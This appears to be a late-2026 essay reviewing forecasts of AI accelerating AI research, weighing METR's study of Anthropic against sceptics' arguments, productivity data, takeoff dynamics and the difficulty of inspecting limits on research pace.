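The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several use Anthropic's own figures or METR's analysis of them, so an error there would affect most of the table. The last result moves later if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusions. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. They could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong. A result this surprising is reason to question the measurement as well as the model.

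### How the sceptics explain the acceleration

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the published estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its own contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3, which is at the top of the range that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

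Outsiders who see only public models have less reason to believe in a steady acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public record could show just one jump, with the arrival of Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Epoch AI, which maintains the public capabilities index, found acceleration on three of four measures but linked it to reasoning models. A new type of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI does none of the research.

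The most detailed challenge concerns compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) pointed out that METR did not rule out experimental compute. A company has good reason to let its researchers run more experiments when they become more productive.

In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, effective labour must rise more than sevenfold to triple software progress. If compute rises in step with labour, each only has to triple. In that case, Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, AI's share of the acceleration would be below 50%.

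AI would still be indirectly responsible for some of that extra compute, because it made the additional experiments worth running. But a company can't keep moving compute from customers to research indefinitely. If Tadepalli is right, Kokotajlo's proposal to limit research and training to 20% of a company's compute would also slow progress more effectively.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's staff as productive as they say. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers worked seven times faster would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster. But OpenAI asked them to compare its latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the answer leaves out whatever they had already gained from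 the older model.

AI's performance on real work gives another reason for caution. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's time horizons greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in practice. At 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times the horizon OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times Google's. The figures in AI 2027 were more than 110 times either company's horizon.

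If the horizon for real work doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April for METR's tests, a 110-fold gap would put it a little over two years behind AI 2027. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 predicted, so the gap was widening. Part of the gap may come from the error in AI 2027's original graph, if Naam used that version.

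On balance, this evidence favours AI 2027's dates over those in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, where AI speeds up research by 40% in early 2030. METR's estimate for late 2026 is already above 40%, and even the version that includes other companies' models is close to it. The 2032 dates remain plausible mainly if Tadepalli is right about both experimental compute and staff surveys. The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, in which AI agents still lose track of long tasks in 2026, fits the evidence less well.

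Earlier dates are also a problem for *AI 2040: Plan A*, because its deal comes in 2029, two years after its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher.

Other forecasters revised their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He advised people to prepare for superintelligence in 2027 but not to rely on plans that work only if it arrives that year.

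### Is one company pulling ahead?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain leads its American competitors by three to nine months. The real race was closer, at least among public models, and the order of the companies had been changing. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, and Tadepalli had also stopped counting it as a contender. But by November its Gemini models were scoring very well on benchmarks, and Tadepalli considered the three companies' public models roughly even.

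Tadepalli cites DeepMind catching up as evidence against a runaway lead. If the company with the best internal AI improved fastest, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, since its published results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

His argument is weaker for internal models than for public ones. Companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time and can run them with far more compute than customers can afford. Two companies could therefore sell similar products while one has much stronger internal models. METR has studied only Anthropic in this depth, so outsiders can't properly compare the companies' internal progress.

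The close race fits Steven Veld's scenario, in which two competitors start one month behind OpenBrain, and Max Harms's prediction that companies would struggle to stay far ahead. But it doesn't refute the AI Futures Project's reply to Harms that small leads become large ones once takeoff is fast. If a company makes progress at twice the old rate, a two-month lead equals four months of ordinary research. In AI 2027, the same lead equals more than eight years of ordinary research by September 2027.

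The evidence on China is less direct. China had far less compute than the United States in 2025, and in the slow branch of the 2032 story it takes the lead only after years of improving its chip industry. China won't have those years if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. Lifland and colleagues think it could probably still steal the training methods for such a model, and perhaps the weights, as it does with Agent-2 in AI 2027. An early takeoff therefore makes theft more important to China and makes its own chip industry less important.

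### Rising revenue, smaller gains at work

Companies have adopted AI quickly, judging by what they pay for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year when it reached the $10 billion range.

These sums are still small compared with the world economy. OpenAI's $20 billion a year was about 0.02% of world output. Growth this fast could change that quickly, because $10 billion growing tenfold a year becomes $1 trillion in two years. But Todd thought Anthropic's growth might slow to the industry's overall rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

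Productivity is harder to measure than revenue. METR has tried by comparing how long software developers take to complete tasks with and without AI. The trial it began in August 2025 suggested that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times faster. But METR (2026) considered the result unreliable and probably too low, because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered.

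Surveys give higher numbers. METR (2026) reported in May that participants said AI tools had increased the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and had made them three times faster. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

The participants expected further gains to be modest. They put AI's effect on the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025, 2 times in March 2026 and 2.5 times in March 2027. If the gain doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding at AI companies, the effect would be more than 6 times by March 2027. The two figures measure different things, but they show that Kokotajlo expects coding at AI companies to change much faster than these participants expected their own work to.

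This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, in which people adopt a product long before it transforms their work. It also fits the early part of the 2032 story, where the economic effects take years to build up. But AI 2027 also predicted little economic upheaval before 2027, so slow effects in 2026 are weak evidence against it.

### The joint predictions, one year on

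In November 2025, AI 2027's team and the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" made several predictions together. None had reached its date a year later, though some were already easier to judge:

- **No strong AGI before 2029.** They called this probable, but Kokotajlo no longer agrees. On Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and he expects superintelligence in 2027.
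- **No new science by AI on its own by early 2029.** This already looked too cautious in late 2026.
- **A world in early 2029 much like that of 2025, with people doing most jobs.** The modest gains in productivity are consistent with this so far, but it would be wrong if AI can do all office work by 2028.

By November 2026 the two teams no longer agreed even about the next few years. The AI Futures Project thought the decisive change could be months away, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expected people and organisations to determine the pace of change.

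### Why fast research does not settle takeoff

AI can transform AI companies long before it transforms the economy, because those companies can use a new model immediately, while hospitals and factories must reorganise before they gain much. Even if AI doubled the pace of research tomorrow, national output would hardly change at first.

Neither fact shows what will happen once AI does all AI research. The speed of takeoff depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI's research ability first doubles in one year. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years if each took 20% less time than the one before, but about 26 years if each took 20% longer. The first year is the same in both cases, so observers could not distinguish them from a rapid start alone.

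Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three steps and asks what METR's study shows about each:

- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because AI at Anthropic provided so much extra labour after only about two years' worth of improvement at the old pace.
- **More labour produces more effective research.** He raised his estimate only slightly. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps. But a shortage of compute could still limit progress to several times its current speed, and some algorithms may work only at scales that companies have not yet reached.
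- **More effective research produces more capable AI.** This link also looks a little stronger, because progress in late 2025 seems to have become easier for reasons other than AI's help.

Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion in capabilities will follow. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

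A superhuman AI researcher might also be slow to master other work. Tadepalli points out that METR studied progress towards automating AI research, whereas people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from AI research to other work, because they expect AI to need data from other fields that an AI company cannot generate itself. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates the claim that AI will soon improve itself from the claims that superintelligence will quickly follow and that it will rapidly transform the world. The evidence from Anthropic bears mainly on the first claim.

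The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts part of the sceptics' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030 but says that current models are less productive because their ability to learn is limited. Ege Erdil, a sceptic, puts the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. In their debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even this lower probability was high enough for governments to need a plan.

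### Diplomacy and a first attempt at inspection

AI companies had started asking for a slowdown before governments agreed on one. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. METR was then midway through its study, which found that Anthropic was speeding up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In its January memo, the Pentagon had treated an AI arms race as an established fact.

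Trump and Xi had at least discussed AI and planned to continue in Shenzhen in November. But such talks fall far short of the inspections and shared limits in Plan A, and an early takeoff would leave little time to agree on them. Lifland and colleagues now want the whole industry to pause first and governments to negotiate an international agreement afterwards. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty.

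METR's study gives some idea of how hard it would be to verify a limit on the pace of research. Anthropic invited the researchers in but did not give them unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models. It let them publish their main conclusions about risk and say where these depended on secret evidence, but it did not let them publish most of the evidence. Two rival governments could use a similar arrangement only if both trusted the inspectors, since neither could check their reasoning.

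The inspectors would also have to work faster. The 11 weeks METR took would be more than a quarter of AI 2027's nine-month takeoff, and METR's estimate was still too imprecise to enforce a strict speed limit. An inspector who found a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 could not tell whether a company had broken a limit of 2.

Anthropic has already set itself a threshold of this kind. It counts AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress if its models improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Before its stock market launch, the company told investors that it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it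 plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Two governments that suspect each other of cheating would probably find it even harder to agree on whether a threshold had been crossed than a company and the reviewers it invited.
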